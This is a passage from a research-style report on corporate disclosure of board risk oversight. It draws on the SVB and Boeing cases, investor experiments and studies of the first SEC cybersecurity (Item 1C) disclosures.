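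SVB's chief risk officer, Laura Izurieta, left the post at the end of April 2022, and the bank had no permanent successor for about eight months. Early in 2023 it announced that it had hired Kim Olson, who had been chief risk officer for the Americas at a large Japanese bank. During the vacancy, the committee lacked the executive who was supposed to bring it the top risks, and the charter made the committee responsible for filling the post.

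SVB prepared its 2022 proxy statement before Izurieta left the post, so the statement could not have reported the vacancy. The bank disclosed when she had left in the proxy statement accompanying its *Notice of 2023 Annual Meeting of Stockholders* (2023), dated February 28, and readers could work out how long the post had been vacant. But the bank failed seven weeks before the April 27 meeting, so shareholders never voted on the directors with that information.

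The bank also reported that its risk committee had met 18 times in 2022, compared with seven times in 2021.

### What the Federal Reserve found

The Federal Reserve concluded in its April 2023 review that Silicon Valley Bank's full board had not received adequate information about the bank's risks and had not held management accountable for them. Management did not properly highlight the bank's problems with liquidity (the ability to pay depositors who want their money back) in its updates to the board until November 2022.

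The bank had repeatedly exceeded its own limits on interest-rate risk. According to the review, managers changed the assumptions in the bank's risk model in 2022, which lowered the measured risk without removing the underlying risk. The review also found that senior executives' pay depended on short-term earnings and returns on equity, and not on any measure of risk.

The Federal Reserve's own staff had supervised SVB, so it had a reason to stress how badly others had run the bank. But it also criticized its supervisors for not fully appreciating the bank's weaknesses and for acting too slowly. It released many of the original letters, so readers can check its account against documents written before the collapse.

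Those letters show that concern about the bank's governance went back several years. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco (2019) wrote to SVB's directors about an inspection of the company's governance and risk management, after giving preliminary results to the chief executive and the chief risk officer. In May 2022, supervisors told the bank to correct serious weaknesses in the board's effectiveness, risk management and internal audit. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *2022 CAMELS Exam* (2022) is a later letter to the chief executive about another examination. CAMELS is the system supervisors use to rate banks on capital, assets, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk.

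Shareholders saw none of this at the time. US law treats such findings as confidential, partly because publishing them could start a run on the bank, so SVB could not have put them in its proxy statement.

### Which of SVB's statements informed readers

The most informative disclosure was the chief risk officer's departure. The bank went eight months without a permanent replacement while interest rates were rising fast, which gave readers a reason to ask who was reporting risks to the directors. The departure alone could have had a harmless explanation.

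SVB reported the number of meetings accurately, but readers learned little from it, which weakens the case for disclosing such figures. A committee may meet 18 times because the board is diligent or because the company is in trouble, and readers could not tell which. According to the Federal Reserve, the additional meetings did not produce adequate oversight. The figure would have been more useful if SVB had explained what prompted the extra meetings.

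The charter's promise of regular reports from the chief risk officer accurately described the bank's arrangements in January 2022. From May onward the post was vacant, and because the charter didn't mention this, it misled anyone who relied on it without knowing. Most disclosures about boards can go out of date in the same way, because companies publish them only once a year.

### The facts that would have warned a reader

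The table lists facts about the two companies that would have worried a shareholder, and shows whether Item 407(h) required the companies to disclose each fact and whether shareholders could have learned it before the disaster.

| Company | Fact | Required by Item 407(h)? | Available to shareholders in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing | No committee was responsible for airplane safety | No | Only by inference from the committees' published duties |
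| Boeing | The board did not discuss airplane safety regularly | No | No |
| Boeing | No procedure brought safety problems to the board | No, though the SEC suggested describing how directors hear from risk managers | No |
| SVB | The post of chief risk officer was vacant for about eight months | No | The proxy statement gave the dates a week before the collapse |
| SVB | Supervisors had criticized the board's effectiveness | No | No, because the findings were confidential |
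| SVB | The bank had repeatedly exceeded its limits on interest-rate risk | No | No |
| SVB | Unrealized losses on bonds it planned to hold to maturity were almost as large as its equity | No, but accounting rules did | Yes, in its financial reports |

Item 407(h) did not require disclosure of any of these facts. The SEC came closest with its suggestion about reporting lines. Boeing could have followed it by explaining how its engineers' safety concerns reached the directors, but it would then have had to admit that it had no procedure for this, create one, or write something vague.

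The clearest public warning about SVB was in its accounts. At the end of 2022, the bonds it planned to hold to maturity were worth about $15 billion less than their value on its books, and its equity was about $16 billion. An investor who understood those two numbers could see the danger without assessing the risk committee. Boeing's accounts contained no comparable figure for the danger in a flight-control system. Disclosure about boards therefore matters more for risks like Boeing's, which don't appear in financial statements until after the harm has occurred.

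Outsiders could have spotted part of the Boeing gap using only public documents. They could have listed the worst things that might happen to an airplane maker, including a crash caused by a design fault, and then searched the proxy statement for the committee responsible for each. They would have found a committee for cybersecurity and one for pension investments, but none for crashes. When a company leaves out its main hazard, outsiders have reason to ask the directors about it, but the omission doesn't prove that no committee oversees the risk, because the word "examples" means the list may be incomplete.

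### What two failures can show

Boeing's filings show that a company can comply with the rule and describe its board's risk oversight at length, yet leave out the risk most likely to kill its customers. SVB's filings show that a company can also have a powerful risk committee and report frequent meetings while its directors lack the information they need.

Both companies were chosen for this comparison only because they failed, so neither case shows how common this is. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 manufacturers publish risk oversight passages, and 300 of them do not mention product safety. Six of those 300 later have a disaster, as do four of the other 700. The disaster rate is then 2% among companies that left safety out and about 0.6% among those that mentioned it, so the omission was a useful warning, even though 98% of the companies that left safety out had no disaster.

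If 600 companies had left safety out instead, with the same ten disasters, the disaster rate would be 1% in both groups (6 of 600 and 4 of 400), and the omission would not help predict a disaster. Someone who studied only the ten disasters would see six omissions in either case. To tell the two cases apart, researchers have to include companies where nothing went wrong, as the statistical studies of ratings and restatements did.

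Hindsight also makes the gaps look more obvious than they were. Anyone who reads Boeing's 2018 proxy statement now knows to search for "safety". A reader in 2018 might have worried instead about trade disputes, defense contracts or the pension fund, which could also have hurt the company. Better oversight might not have prevented either disaster. A safety committee might have asked about the flight-control software, or it might have accepted management's assurances that the plane was safe.

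A later Boeing case shows why an accident is a poor measure of a board. In January 2024, a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of a 737 MAX during an Alaska Airlines flight. Shareholders, including two Ohio public pension funds, again sued over the board's oversight. Zurn, by then a justice of the Delaware Supreme Court, dismissed the suit in the state's Court of Chancery (*In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*, 2026).

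This time the records described detailed reports to the board and its committees on safety, manufacturing and compliance, along with management's responses, according to *Delaware Court of Chancery Reinforces Limits on Oversight Liability* by Nelles, Traps and Engebretson-Schooley. They are partners at the law firm that represented Boeing, so they have reason to present the ruling favorably. But Skadden, another law firm, also describes records of dedicated monitoring in *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing* (2026), and notes that the board had agreed to slow production for the sake of quality and safety.

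The plaintiffs had argued that the many reports about manufacturing risks were themselves a warning that the board ignored. Zurn replied that this would turn thorough reporting into evidence of disloyalty. If she had accepted the argument, boards would have had a reason to ask for fewer reports.

A sample of companies chosen because they had accidents would count Boeing as a failure in both 2018 and 2024, although, according to the records, the board paid very different amounts of attention to safety in the two periods. But the dismissal does not show that the later board oversaw safety well. The plaintiffs had to allege facts pointing to bad faith, and an honest, well-informed board can still make poor decisions.

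## How investors respond to the disclosure in experiments

Readers learn little if they respond to the wrong features of a disclosure, even if good and poor boards describe their oversight differently. Researchers can't easily tell from real investments which features investors respond to, because a proxy statement reaches investors along with earnings reports, news and share prices. Some researchers have therefore written risk disclosures for invented companies and given different versions to different groups of investors.

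### Two invented paper companies

In her doctoral dissertation, *Examining the Effects of Varying Levels of Similar or Dissimilar Detail*, Demek (2014) tested whether investors prefer a company that describes the same oversight in more detail. She recruited 128 nonprofessional investors through an online panel. All had at least a bachelor's degree and had invested before, making 15 investments on average. They received $15 each and took about ten minutes.

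The participants imagined that they had $5,000 to invest in two makers of paper products. They first read a short overview of each. Aspen Paper was a regional manufacturer that sold to dollar stores and other discount retailers in the United States. Larch International, meant to be the riskier company, had plants in three countries, made 45% of its sales abroad, and faced risks from exchange rates and foreign regulation.

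Participants then read each company's risk oversight passage. Every passage described the same five practices, which Demek chose because they were common in real filings. For example, the full board was responsible for risk oversight, and the compensation committee oversaw risks from pay.

The two versions of the disclosure differed only in detail. In the less detailed one, the audit committee discussed risks "throughout the year" and the compensation committee evaluated pay "periodically". In the more detailed one, the audit committee discussed risks "on a quarterly basis", the compensation committee evaluated pay "at least annually", and the text explained more fully who reported what to whom.

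Finally, the participants rated how involved each board was in risk oversight and how effective the board and senior managers were at managing risks, both on nine-point scales. They also divided the $5,000 between the companies.

Demek randomly assigned participants to four groups, each of which saw a different combination of texts. She reports the results as differences between the two companies. The dollar amounts in the table follow from those differences because participants had to invest the whole sum. The rating gaps are Aspen's average rating minus Larch's, so a negative number means participants rated the riskier company higher.

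| Aspen's text (safer company) | Larch's text (riskier company) | Participants | Invested in Aspen | Invested in Larch | Gap in board involvement | Gap in effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less detailed | Less detailed | 27 | $3,086 | $1,914 | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| More detailed | More detailed | 25 | $2,795 | $2,205 | 0.04 | −0.16 |
| More detailed | Less detailed | 35 | $2,870 | $2,130 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
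| Less detailed | More detailed | 41 | $2,185 | $2,815 | −0.46 | −0.46 |

Investors put more money into the safer company in every group except the one where the riskier company had the more detailed text. That group also rated Larch's board as more involved in risk oversight and Larch as better at managing risks, although both companies described the same practices.

On all three measures, Demek found that the effect of detail depended on what the other company had written. If it did not, results this strong would arise about 2% of the time for board involvement, 0.1% for effectiveness, and less than 0.1% for the money invested.

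The table also shows that detail did not always help. Larch received about $900 more with a detailed text than with a vague one when Aspen's text was vague, but only about $75 more when Aspen's was detailed. Aspen received about $215 less when only its text was detailed than when both texts were vague. The $75 and $215 differences are small enough to be due to chance. Investors seem to have penalized Aspen, the safer company, for being vaguer than its riskier rival, without rewarding it for being more detailed. Demek's conclusion that detailed disclosures are more persuasive when two companies' texts differ is therefore somewhat too broad.

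### How far this supports the fear of false comfort

Some commenters on the SEC's 2009 proposal feared that the disclosure would make investors think a company's risks were under better control than they were. Demek's experiment supports this fear in one case, when investors compared a company with a rival that described its oversight more vaguely. A more detailed description then raised Larch's share of the money from 38% to 56%, even though its business and oversight practices stayed the same.

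The shift of money is not necessarily a mistake. In standard finance theory, riskier shares pay more on average, so an investor might reasonably prefer Larch at the right price, and the participants saw no prices. Demek replies that people in practice tend to expect higher returns from companies they consider safe. The ratings are better evidence of false comfort because they measure beliefs about oversight directly, but they differed by less than half a point on a nine-point scale. She also calculated that only about 28% of the effect on investment came through the ratings. Something else, perhaps a feeling that the company with the more detailed disclosure was more trustworthy, explained the rest.

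The two versions also may not have described identical oversight. An audit committee that discusses risk only twice a year could truthfully say it does so "throughout the year" but not "quarterly." A reader who thought better of the board that committed to a schedule was responding to a checkable fact.

Demek tried to rule this out with a pre-test on 44 undergraduates, each of whom read one version and marked which of 13 oversight practices it mentioned. Both groups marked about five. But the list did not include how often a committee met, so the pre-test could not show whether one group had learned more about meeting frequency than the other.

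A result from the same pre-test limits the main finding. The students rated how far the text persuaded them that the board and management were managing risks effectively. The detailed version scored 4.52 out of 7 and the vaguer one 4.86, a difference that could easily be chance. Detail made a difference only in the main experiment, where participants read two companies' passages one after the other. Detail may influence people who compare companies this way, while someone who reads a single proxy statement may not notice that it is vague.

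The experiment differs from real investing in other ways. Participants saw Larch as only slightly riskier than the other company, with an average answer of 4.50 on a seven-point scale where 4 meant equal risk. That probably made it easier for a few extra sentences to reverse their preference. They had no accounts, news or analysts' reports, and Demek accepts that other information about risk might change the result. Both passages also stated that S&P had rated the company's risk management "Good". Readers of a real paper company's filing would rarely see such a rating, since S&P keeps most of them private.

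### When the disclosure has no effect or backfires

Every participant in Demek's main experiment read a disclosure from both companies, so she could not tell whether having a disclosure is better than having none. Suh and Ugrin (2015), in *Negativity Bias in Investors’ Reactions to Board of Directors’ Risk Oversight Disclosure*, tested this with 62 people who evaluated or invested in shares regularly or professionally. Negativity bias is the tendency to give bad news more weight than equally strong good news. In their experiment, the bad news was a company's financial disclosures showing high operational and financial risk, and the good news was a description of its board's leadership and risk oversight.

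When the company's risks were high, adding the description of the board's risk oversight made no significant difference to how attractive investors found the company or to their investment judgments. With only 62 participants, the researchers could have missed a modest effect, but the result does not support the idea that such a description can reassure experienced investors about a high-risk company.

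When the company's risks were low, investors who read the description of how its board oversees risk worried more, thought a catastrophe more possible, found the risks less familiar, and judged the company less favorably. The description may have reminded them of dangers they had not been considering.

Suh and Ugrin's finding doesn't contradict Demek's results, because they varied whether there was a disclosure and she varied its wording. Since 2010 every company that falls under the rule has had to publish a description, so investors choosing between companies mostly see differences in wording. Suh and Ugrin's comparison is more relevant to whether the rule was a good idea. The SEC hoped disclosure would move money toward companies that handle risk well, but a description does little to achieve that if it makes sound companies look worse and doesn't change how investors see risky ones.

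In a more recent study, *Fruitless effort?*, Miao, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave nonprofessional investors a specific description of a company's risk management, a generic one, or none. The specific description led to more favorable judgments than no description, while the generic one made hardly any difference. A further experiment indicated that length did not explain the result. Giving generic descriptions little weight is sensible if every company can publish them.

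Specific wording can also make investors more comfortable with a risk. *How Causal Focus and Specificity in Risk Factor Disclosures* reports experiments on passages about the risks themselves. When a passage dealt with the causes of a risk, more names and numbers made investors more willing to invest, because the uncertainty felt more knowable. An investor who reads exactly which valve might fail may feel better about a plant, even though the valve is no less likely to fail. Fanning, Agoglia and Piercey (2015), in *Unintended Consequences of Lowering Disclosure Thresholds*, found that disclosing more risks can also lower investors' perception of risk.

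### How detail can both inform and mislead

Beasley and colleagues found that companies with S&P's strongest grade mentioned more oversight practices than others did, which suggests that readers are right to pay attention to specifics. Demek's results suggest that specifics can mislead them. Both can be right, because Beasley and colleagues examined whether better companies write differently, while Demek gave both companies in her experiment the same practices and tested whether readers would see a difference anyway. Her design removed any connection between detail and the quality of oversight, so her experiment can't show how often detail misleads investors in real filings.

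The two studies also measured different things. A company in the S&P study earned points for each additional practice it mentioned, while Demek kept the number of practices at five and varied how fully each text described them. The measure that went with better grades was close to a count of distinct practices, so an investor who is impressed by a fuller account of the same practices is relying on something else.

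Even where detailed disclosure signals better oversight on average, it will mislead some investors, because they cannot check whether a particular company is an exception. The signal will also weaken if companies with poorer oversight write detailed disclosures too. Demek's experiment suggests that a risky company has good reason to do so when its rival's disclosure is vague, and it could easily copy most of the wording she added, apart from the stated frequencies. If enough companies did this, investors who still favored detail would be rewarding them for how they wrote their disclosures.

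### How professional investors use the disclosure

Professional investors control far more votes than the kind of people Demek recruited. *2015 Investor Survey Deconstructing Proxy Statements* (RR Donnelley, Equilar, and the Rock Center for Corporate Governance, 2015), which put the ideal length of a proxy statement at 25 pages, also covered risk oversight. Of the 64 institutions surveyed, 43% read the risk oversight disclosure and relied on it when voting, which ranked it eighth among 20 topics. For investment decisions the share was only 29%, but the topic ranked fourth. Only 16% thought companies disclosed risk oversight very clearly and effectively, and 65% found the relation between executive pay and risk "not at all" clear.

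These findings are self-reported, and RR Donnelley sells help with designing proxy statements, so it had a commercial interest in finding that they were unclear. The investors said they read only 32% of a typical proxy statement, and those managing more than $100 billion said they read 18%. Asked to name companies with exemplary proxy statements, one respondent chose SVB Financial Group, the parent of Silicon Valley Bank, for its effective use of "graphics, tables and charts". The bank collapsed about eight years later. The respondent was praising the presentation, but the example shows that a well-designed proxy statement can reveal little about a board.

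Records of who opens filings on the SEC's website can be used to check what investors claim. Iliev, Kalodimos and Lowry (2019), in *Investors’ Attention to Corporate Governance*, found that the five largest mutual fund families opened the proxy statements of 29% of the companies they owned. Funds that track an index did less of this research. In the published version, they report that investors concentrate on large companies and on those that meet outside the busy spring season. Very few investors may therefore read the disclosure of a small company that meets in spring, even if it is excellent. However, the records leave out reading done elsewhere, and in the 2015 survey more investors preferred to get proxy statements through a proxy adviser's voting platform (39%) than from the SEC's website (32%).

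The reasons investors publish for their votes are the best evidence of whether the risk passage affected a vote, since opening a document doesn't show that it did. In the draft paper *Voting Rationales*, Michaely, Rubio and Yi (2023) collected nearly a million of these reasons and used a language model to sort the ones given for opposing directors. The most common were a lack of independence (21%) and a lack of board diversity (18%), followed by general governance concerns and long tenure (13% each).

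Risk oversight is not among the twelve reasons listed in the paper's introduction. But 6% of the reasons concerned a chief executive who also chairs the board, which companies must disclose under the same Item 407(h). That disclosure is a yes or no, so an investor can have a policy on it. It is much harder to oppose a director over a risk oversight passage that resembles every other company's. Some objections to risk oversight may fall under broader categories, and most investors publish no reasons at all, with only 5.4% of votes in 2021 accompanied by one.

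Proxy advisers, the firms that recommend how to vote, may use the passage on investors' behalf. In the 2015 survey, 63% of institutions relied on such firms when voting. Michaely and colleagues asked ISS, one of the two leading advisers, for the reasons behind its recommendations, but ISS would not share them with academics. They instead inferred what they could from investors who followed ISS or its rival Glass Lewis at least 99% of the time. Those following the same adviser gave almost identical reasons for their votes, with average cosine similarities of 0.96 for ISS and 0.99 for Glass Lewis, compared with 0.43 among investors in general. If either firm misinterpreted a detailed passage, many of its clients would probably repeat the error.

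## What the first cybersecurity disclosures showed

Experiments with invented companies can't show what happens when real companies publish disclosures. Under the 2023 rule, thousands of companies published their first disclosures in 2024 under Item 1C, the section of the 10-K in which they respond to Item 106. Researchers could then compare the texts and check whether share prices moved.

### How much companies wrote, and about what

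Haapamäki and Sihvonen (2026), in *Mandatory cybersecurity disclosure*, collected 3,440 of these disclosures and measured each in three ways:

- Length is the number of words. The average was 739, and half of the disclosures had between 516 and 925.
- Specificity is the number of names, dates, quantities and similar details per word, much as in the 2018 working paper. It averaged 0.05, or about 37 details in a disclosure of average length.
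- Bloat is the share of the text that disappears when a language model summarizes it. It averaged 0.59, so a typical summary was about two-fifths as long as the original.

The bloat score detects repetition within one disclosure but not copying between companies, so a concise paragraph copied from a competitor would do well. The specificity score counts naming a technical standard as much as stating how many times a committee met.

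Haapamäki and Sihvonen also trained a program to sort sentences by topic. About 43% of the sentences in Item 1C described processes for handling risk, 20% the board's oversight and 13% management's role. The median company wrote 29 sentences, which works out to about six on the board and four on management. Only about 1% of sentences in the cybersecurity passages of the same companies' risk factors concerned the board, and those passages did not get shorter when Item 1C appeared.

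The researchers conclude that companies added new content instead of moving old content. That holds for the risk factors, but some of the six sentences may be old. A company that described its board's role in cybersecurity before 2024 would usually have done so in its proxy statement, which the study did not examine. Boeing's 2018 proxy statement, for example, already listed cybersecurity as a responsibility of the Audit Committee.

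### Which companies disclosed more

Disclosures varied most with company size. Companies worth more than $10 billion wrote about 900 words on average, and those worth less than $10 million wrote about 500. Larger companies were also more specific, but their text contained more filler. More profitable and more indebted companies followed the same pattern. Where institutions such as pension funds owned more of the shares, disclosures were longer and contained more filler but were no more specific, which again gives little support to the hope that shareholder pressure improves the text.

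Companies tended to write like their closest competitors. Companies whose previous 10-K used more legal language, which Haapamäki and Sihvonen treat as a sign of litigation risk, wrote shorter and less specific disclosures. Neither an earlier cyberattack nor known weaknesses in computer controls was associated with how specific a company's disclosure was. All the factors together explained less than a fifth of the variation among disclosures.

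Companies whose boards had a risk committee wrote disclosures about 6% longer than those of similar companies without one. Their disclosures were also more specific, apparently by two or three details in a disclosure of average length. This could mean that such boards are more attentive, but it could also be partly automatic, because a company with a risk committee has one more body to name. Having a technology committee made no detectable difference.

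### How share prices responded

To see whether investors cared, Haapamäki and Sihvonen ran an event study, which measures how a share price moves around a particular date. They used the three trading days centered on the 10-K filing. For each day they subtracted the return on the whole market (m) from the company's return (r), to remove movements that affected all shares. They then added up the three differences and ignored the sign:

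price reaction = |(r₁ − m₁) + (r₂ − m₂) + (r₃ − m₃)|

Ignoring the sign makes sense because a disclosure could be good or bad news. The researchers dropped shares priced at $1 or less. They also dropped filings made within days of the annual earnings announcement, because investors would have been reacting to the profits. That left 1,204 filings. The researchers also compared trading volume in the three days with its earlier level.

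Share prices and trading volume did not move more when the disclosure was longer, more specific or less bloated. The study could have missed a small effect. By a rough calculation from its published figures, a typical difference in specificity could still have changed the price reaction by about 0.3 percentage points in either direction. The result was the same for companies with and without earlier attacks, for industries with high and low cyber risk, and for companies that had recently reported an incident on Form 8-K, though there were only 32 in that last group.

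Every filing in the sample contained an Item 1C, so the study compares one kind of disclosure with another. It can't show how prices would have moved if companies hadn't published an Item 1C.

The researchers found no clear effect in two further tests. Analysts did not significantly increase their questions about cybersecurity on US companies' earnings calls in 2024, compared with calls by foreign companies. The researchers also looked at companies that forgot Item 1C and added it later in an amended 10-K. Readers opened these amendments about 25% more than expected from other amendments, but there were only 11 such companies, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

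### What the lack of a reaction can mean

Investors may have found nothing new because the text was generic. Haapamäki and Sihvonen interviewed four industry experts, who all thought companies wrote the disclosures mainly to comply with the rule. The experts said companies feared lawsuits and did not want to reveal their defenses to attackers. They thought the rule's main benefit was that it made companies document their arrangements internally.

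The information may also have been public already. Haapamäki and Sihvonen point to a theory that annual disclosures mostly confirm what the market has learned from faster reports, such as those on Form 8-K. They favor this explanation but concede that they cannot rule out that the text was uninformative. The theory fits disclosures about incidents better than those about boards, because an 8-K about a data theft doesn't show which committee oversees security. Investors could have learned that from earlier proxy statements if the company had included it there.

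Prices may also be too imprecise to measure information about rare events. Suppose a severe breach would cost a company 10% of its value, and the chance of one over the coming years is 5% with a good board and 10% with a poor one. The company would then be worth 0.5% more with a good board. A statement that raises the probability of a good board from 40% to 57%, as in the example about the head of risk, would add 17% of that 0.5%, or less than 0.1%. The study could not have detected so small a change, even though a good board halves the chance of a severe breach.

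Investors do care about breaches once they happen. According to a review of 45 event studies that Haapamäki and Sihvonen cite, share prices fell significantly after news of a breach in about three-quarters of cases. But the share price reflects only shareholders' losses. If thieves empty customers' bank accounts and the company doesn't have to compensate the customers, the price won't reflect most of the harm.

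The distinction matters for policy because opponents of the rule could cite a finding that nobody reacted. Five trade groups for banks and securities firms wrote to the SEC in April 2026 (SIFMA's *Comment on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026)). According to freewritings.law (2026), they want the agency to rescind or narrow both Item 106 and the incident reports, and they object that no other risk has its own prescriptive requirement. Wang reports a milder suggestion, which is to simplify Item 106 so that it does not end up "shaming or indirectly compelling companies to change practices." A price study provides little evidence about that second complaint, which concerns companies' conduct rather than what investors learn.

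### What the largest companies wrote about their boards

Gibson Dunn, a law firm that advises companies on their filings, read the first Item 1C disclosures of 97 companies in the S&P 100 for its *Cybersecurity Overview* (2024). The disclosures averaged 980 words, and the longest was more than five times as long as the shortest.

At 66% of the companies, a committee had primary responsibility for overseeing cyber risk. At 28%, the board and a committee shared responsibility, and at 6% the full board kept it. Where a committee was involved, 78% of companies used the audit committee and 19% used a risk committee. Item 106 doesn't require companies to disclose how much time the committee spends on security.

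All 97 companies disclosed that the board or the committee received reports from management, and 82% described these reports as regular. Gibson Dunn counted a company in the 82% if it gave an interval, such as quarterly, or used the word "regularly," but not if it used "periodically" or "as needed." The 82% may therefore include companies that gave no interval.

PwC's *Unpacking the first wave of Form 10-K cyber disclosures* covers more than 200 early filers. Most disclosed that a security executive updated the board periodically, but only 33% gave a specific interval, and 8% mentioned briefings or training for directors. PwC used a generative AI model to read the filings and calls the work an early proof of concept, so the percentages may contain mistakes. Its sample also differs from Gibson Dunn's. Even so, the gap between PwC's 33% and Gibson Dunn's 82% is about what one would expect if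 many companies write "regularly" without giving an interval.

Two-thirds of the companies in Gibson Dunn's survey followed the rule's structure, dividing their disclosure into one part on risk management and strategy and another on governance. Another 23% used no headings, and 11% chose their own. The rule also required companies to state whether cyber risks had materially affected them or were reasonably likely to. In response, 40% largely repeated the rule's words in the negative, often with qualifiers such as "not aware."

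About 14% of companies reported that they had directors with experience in information security, although the SEC had decided not to require this disclosure. The law firm Gibson Dunn suspects that they may have done so because the proxy adviser ISS considers how many directors have such skills when it scores companies on their governance.

### Comments from SEC staff and later filings

By the end of November 2024, SEC staff had sent five comment letters about Item 1C, none of them to the 97 large companies. Gibson Dunn reports that two went to companies that had omitted the section. In another, the staff asked the modeling agency Wilhelmina to clear up inconsistent statements about outside consultants and to describe its managers' expertise. The staff also asked the software company Blackbaud how it had integrated cybersecurity into its wider risk management. Blackbaud replied that the processes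 were "well integrated" and promised more detail in future filings.

Only the letter to TNF Pharmaceuticals dealt with the board. The staff asked the company to describe the responsibilities of its executives and directors, and to identify the managers in charge. According to Gibson Dunn's description of the five letters, the staff did not ask any of the companies how often directors discussed cybersecurity. The staff had probed further in 2022, when their letters on Item 407(h) went well beyond the wording of that rule.

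Mayer Brown's *Fewer comment letters, sharper focus* (2025) reports that the SEC's comments in 2025 also included requests for more information about managers' roles and expertise. Companies had less reason to fear a letter by then, since the total number of SEC comment letters on all subjects fell in the year to June 2025, according to Breheny, Fox and colleagues in *Matters To Consider for the 2026 Annual Meeting and Reporting Season*.

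Most of the research covers only the 2024 filings, so it is not yet clear how much companies changed their text in 2025 and 2026. PwC found that companies filing later in the first season disclosed more, and thought they may have learned from the earlier filings. Lynn (2024), in *The Other Cybersecurity Disclosure*, a blog post for securities lawyers, found the first disclosures shorter and less detailed than he had expected, and predicted that companies would revise them to be more like their peers'. Both accounts suggest disclosures becoming more alike, which can raise the average amount of detail while making companies harder to tell apart.

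EY's *Cyber and AI oversight disclosures* (2025) reports that companies in 2025 described strengthening their defenses as attacks became more sophisticated. This is new information about risk management, but companies have less reason to change their passages on board oversight from year to year.

Companies began adding the computer tags that the rule requires in their 2025 filings. In one tag, they must answer "true" or "false" to whether cyber risks have materially affected them or are reasonably likely to. In 2024, 22% of the companies in Gibson Dunn's survey did not answer that question in Item 1C, and most of those referred readers to the risk factors. A true-or-false answer is harder to make vague than a paragraph, but this tag covers the risk and not the board's oversight of it.

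### Filings from companies hit by ransomware

In *How informative are cybersecurity risk disclosures?*, Adams and Moore (2025) of the University of Tulsa took the slower approach of reading the text themselves. They used a list of ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock up a victim's data and demand payment, to identify 61 listed US companies attacked between 2018 and 2021. They then used keywords such as "breach" and "malware" to extract 7,681 statements from the companies' 10-Ks for 2018 to 2023.

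The statements were sorted into four groups: risks that might materialize, steps to reduce risk, responses to an incident, and damage suffered. Two readers who separately sorted a sample of 595 statements agreed fairly well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.69 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance).

The median number of cybersecurity statements per filing, not counting Item 1C, rose from 11 in 2018 to 24 in 2023. Most were about what might go wrong. Only 18% of companies hit by ransomware had named it as a risk beforehand, while 59% did so afterward. After an attack, 97% warned that an incident could hurt their reputation, but only 27% acknowledged that one had. Not all of that gap is evasion, because a company can honestly be unsure whether its reputation has suffered.

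Adams and Moore found that 89% of the companies warned of material harm in some form, usually in vague terms that would fit any business. Nineteen companies called their own incidents immaterial. Of the 14 companies that put a figure on their losses, those that used that label had lost a median of $17.9 million and the rest a median of $44.5 million. The difference was not statistically significant, and the researchers conclude that investors learn little from the label. With 14 companies, though, the test would have detected only a huge difference.

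Some companies disclosed much more. The insurer CNA Financial gave the month it was attacked, named ransomware as the cause, and explained whose personal information the attackers had copied and when it notified those people. It did not give the cost of the attack.

These findings on generic text mostly concern what companies wrote before the new rule took effect. Item 1C appeared in the latest filings of 38 of the companies. When Adams and Moore included it, the median number of statements about reducing risk rose from 1 to 19. They left it out of the rest of their analysis because it was so new, so they don't show whether the added statements were any less generic than the old ones.

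### Whether the text predicts attacks

The obvious test of Item 1C is whether companies with better disclosures later suffered fewer breaches. Haapamäki and Sihvonen leave this to future research, and nobody seems to have published such a test yet.

The ransomware study looked at older filings from 61 companies, all of which had been attacked. Of the 47 that reported no dollar figure for damage, 26 had described before the attack steps to reduce risk, compared with 4 of the 14 that did report a figure. Adams and Moore suggest that companies that disclose such steps in advance may lose less money. But a gap that large would arise by chance about 13% of the time, and a company that reports no figure may still have lost a lot. Because the study includes only companies that were attacked, it also can't show whether disclosure goes with a lower chance of attack.

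Earlier research gives reason to doubt how much outsiders can learn from these disclosures. Haapamäki and Sihvonen recount that few companies mentioned cyber risk before the SEC's 2011 guidance, and those that did were more likely to suffer an incident later. After the guidance, far more companies mentioned it, and the link with later breaches weakened, so a mention became weaker evidence of risk. Item 106 goes further than the guidance by requiring every company to write something.

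In *Cybersecurity Show-and-Tell*, Varghese, Tosyali and Hansen found that companies with a history of breaches gave more space to certain themes in the new disclosures, which they interpret as an effort to show investors that security has improved. Haapamäki and Sihvonen found no effect of past attacks on the disclosures' length or specificity. The two results are compatible, because a company can change what it emphasizes without writing more. Neither result shows that a company's security or its board improved.

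Researchers could also compare Item 1C with evidence from outside the company. Adams and Moore describe work in which researchers predicted incidents from misconfigured networks and malicious traffic, which outsiders can observe over the internet. No published study appears to have compared Item 1C text with security ratings based on such data. Agreement would mainly support what companies write about their managers, because a network scan can't show whether directors ask good questions.

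AT&T's disclosure shows how little a description of board oversight may tell outsiders about a single company's security. In its February 2024 10-K, AT&T said its board had delegated cybersecurity oversight to the Audit Committee, which reviewed the risks and management's response to them. Two months later, attackers copied records of its customers' calls and texts from an outside cloud platform. The passage contained no hint of the weakness. The theft does not prove that the committee was careless, either, since the same passage would have been just as accurate at a company that nobody attacked.

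### Comparison with Item 407(h)

Disclosures under Item 106 indicate whether a more prescriptive rule produces better descriptions of boards. The table shows what the 97 companies in Gibson Dunn's survey disclosed, separating facts about management from facts about the board.

| Fact disclosed | Concerns | Named in Item 106? | Share of companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which managers are responsible | Management | Yes | 99% |
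| Those managers' experience or qualifications | Management | Yes | 88% |
| A chief information security officer | Management | No | 78% |
| The board or a committee receives reports from management | Board | Yes | 100% |
| A committee has primary or shared responsibility | Board | Yes | 94% |
| The reports are "regular" | Board | No | 82% |
| Some incidents or risks go up to the board or committee by a set process | Board | No | 61% |
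| Directors have experience in information security | Board | No | 14% |

Companies nearly always disclosed the items the rule lists. For management, these include some checkable details, such as an executive's previous jobs and years of experience (15 to more than 30, where companies gave a figure). For the board, they include only the name of a committee and the existence of a reporting line.

No study has applied the same measure to both rules, so any comparison has to use counts from different samples. Companies named a committee more often under Item 106. Of the early cybersecurity disclosures examined, 94% named one, while about half of the companies in the S&P study mentioned in their proxy statements that the board had delegated risk oversight to a committee. There is no sign of progress on disclosing how often boards receive reports. PwC found a specific interval in 33% of early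 Item 1C disclosures. In the S&P study, a little under half of the strong and satisfactory companies mentioned a report on top risks at least once a year, under a rule that required even less.

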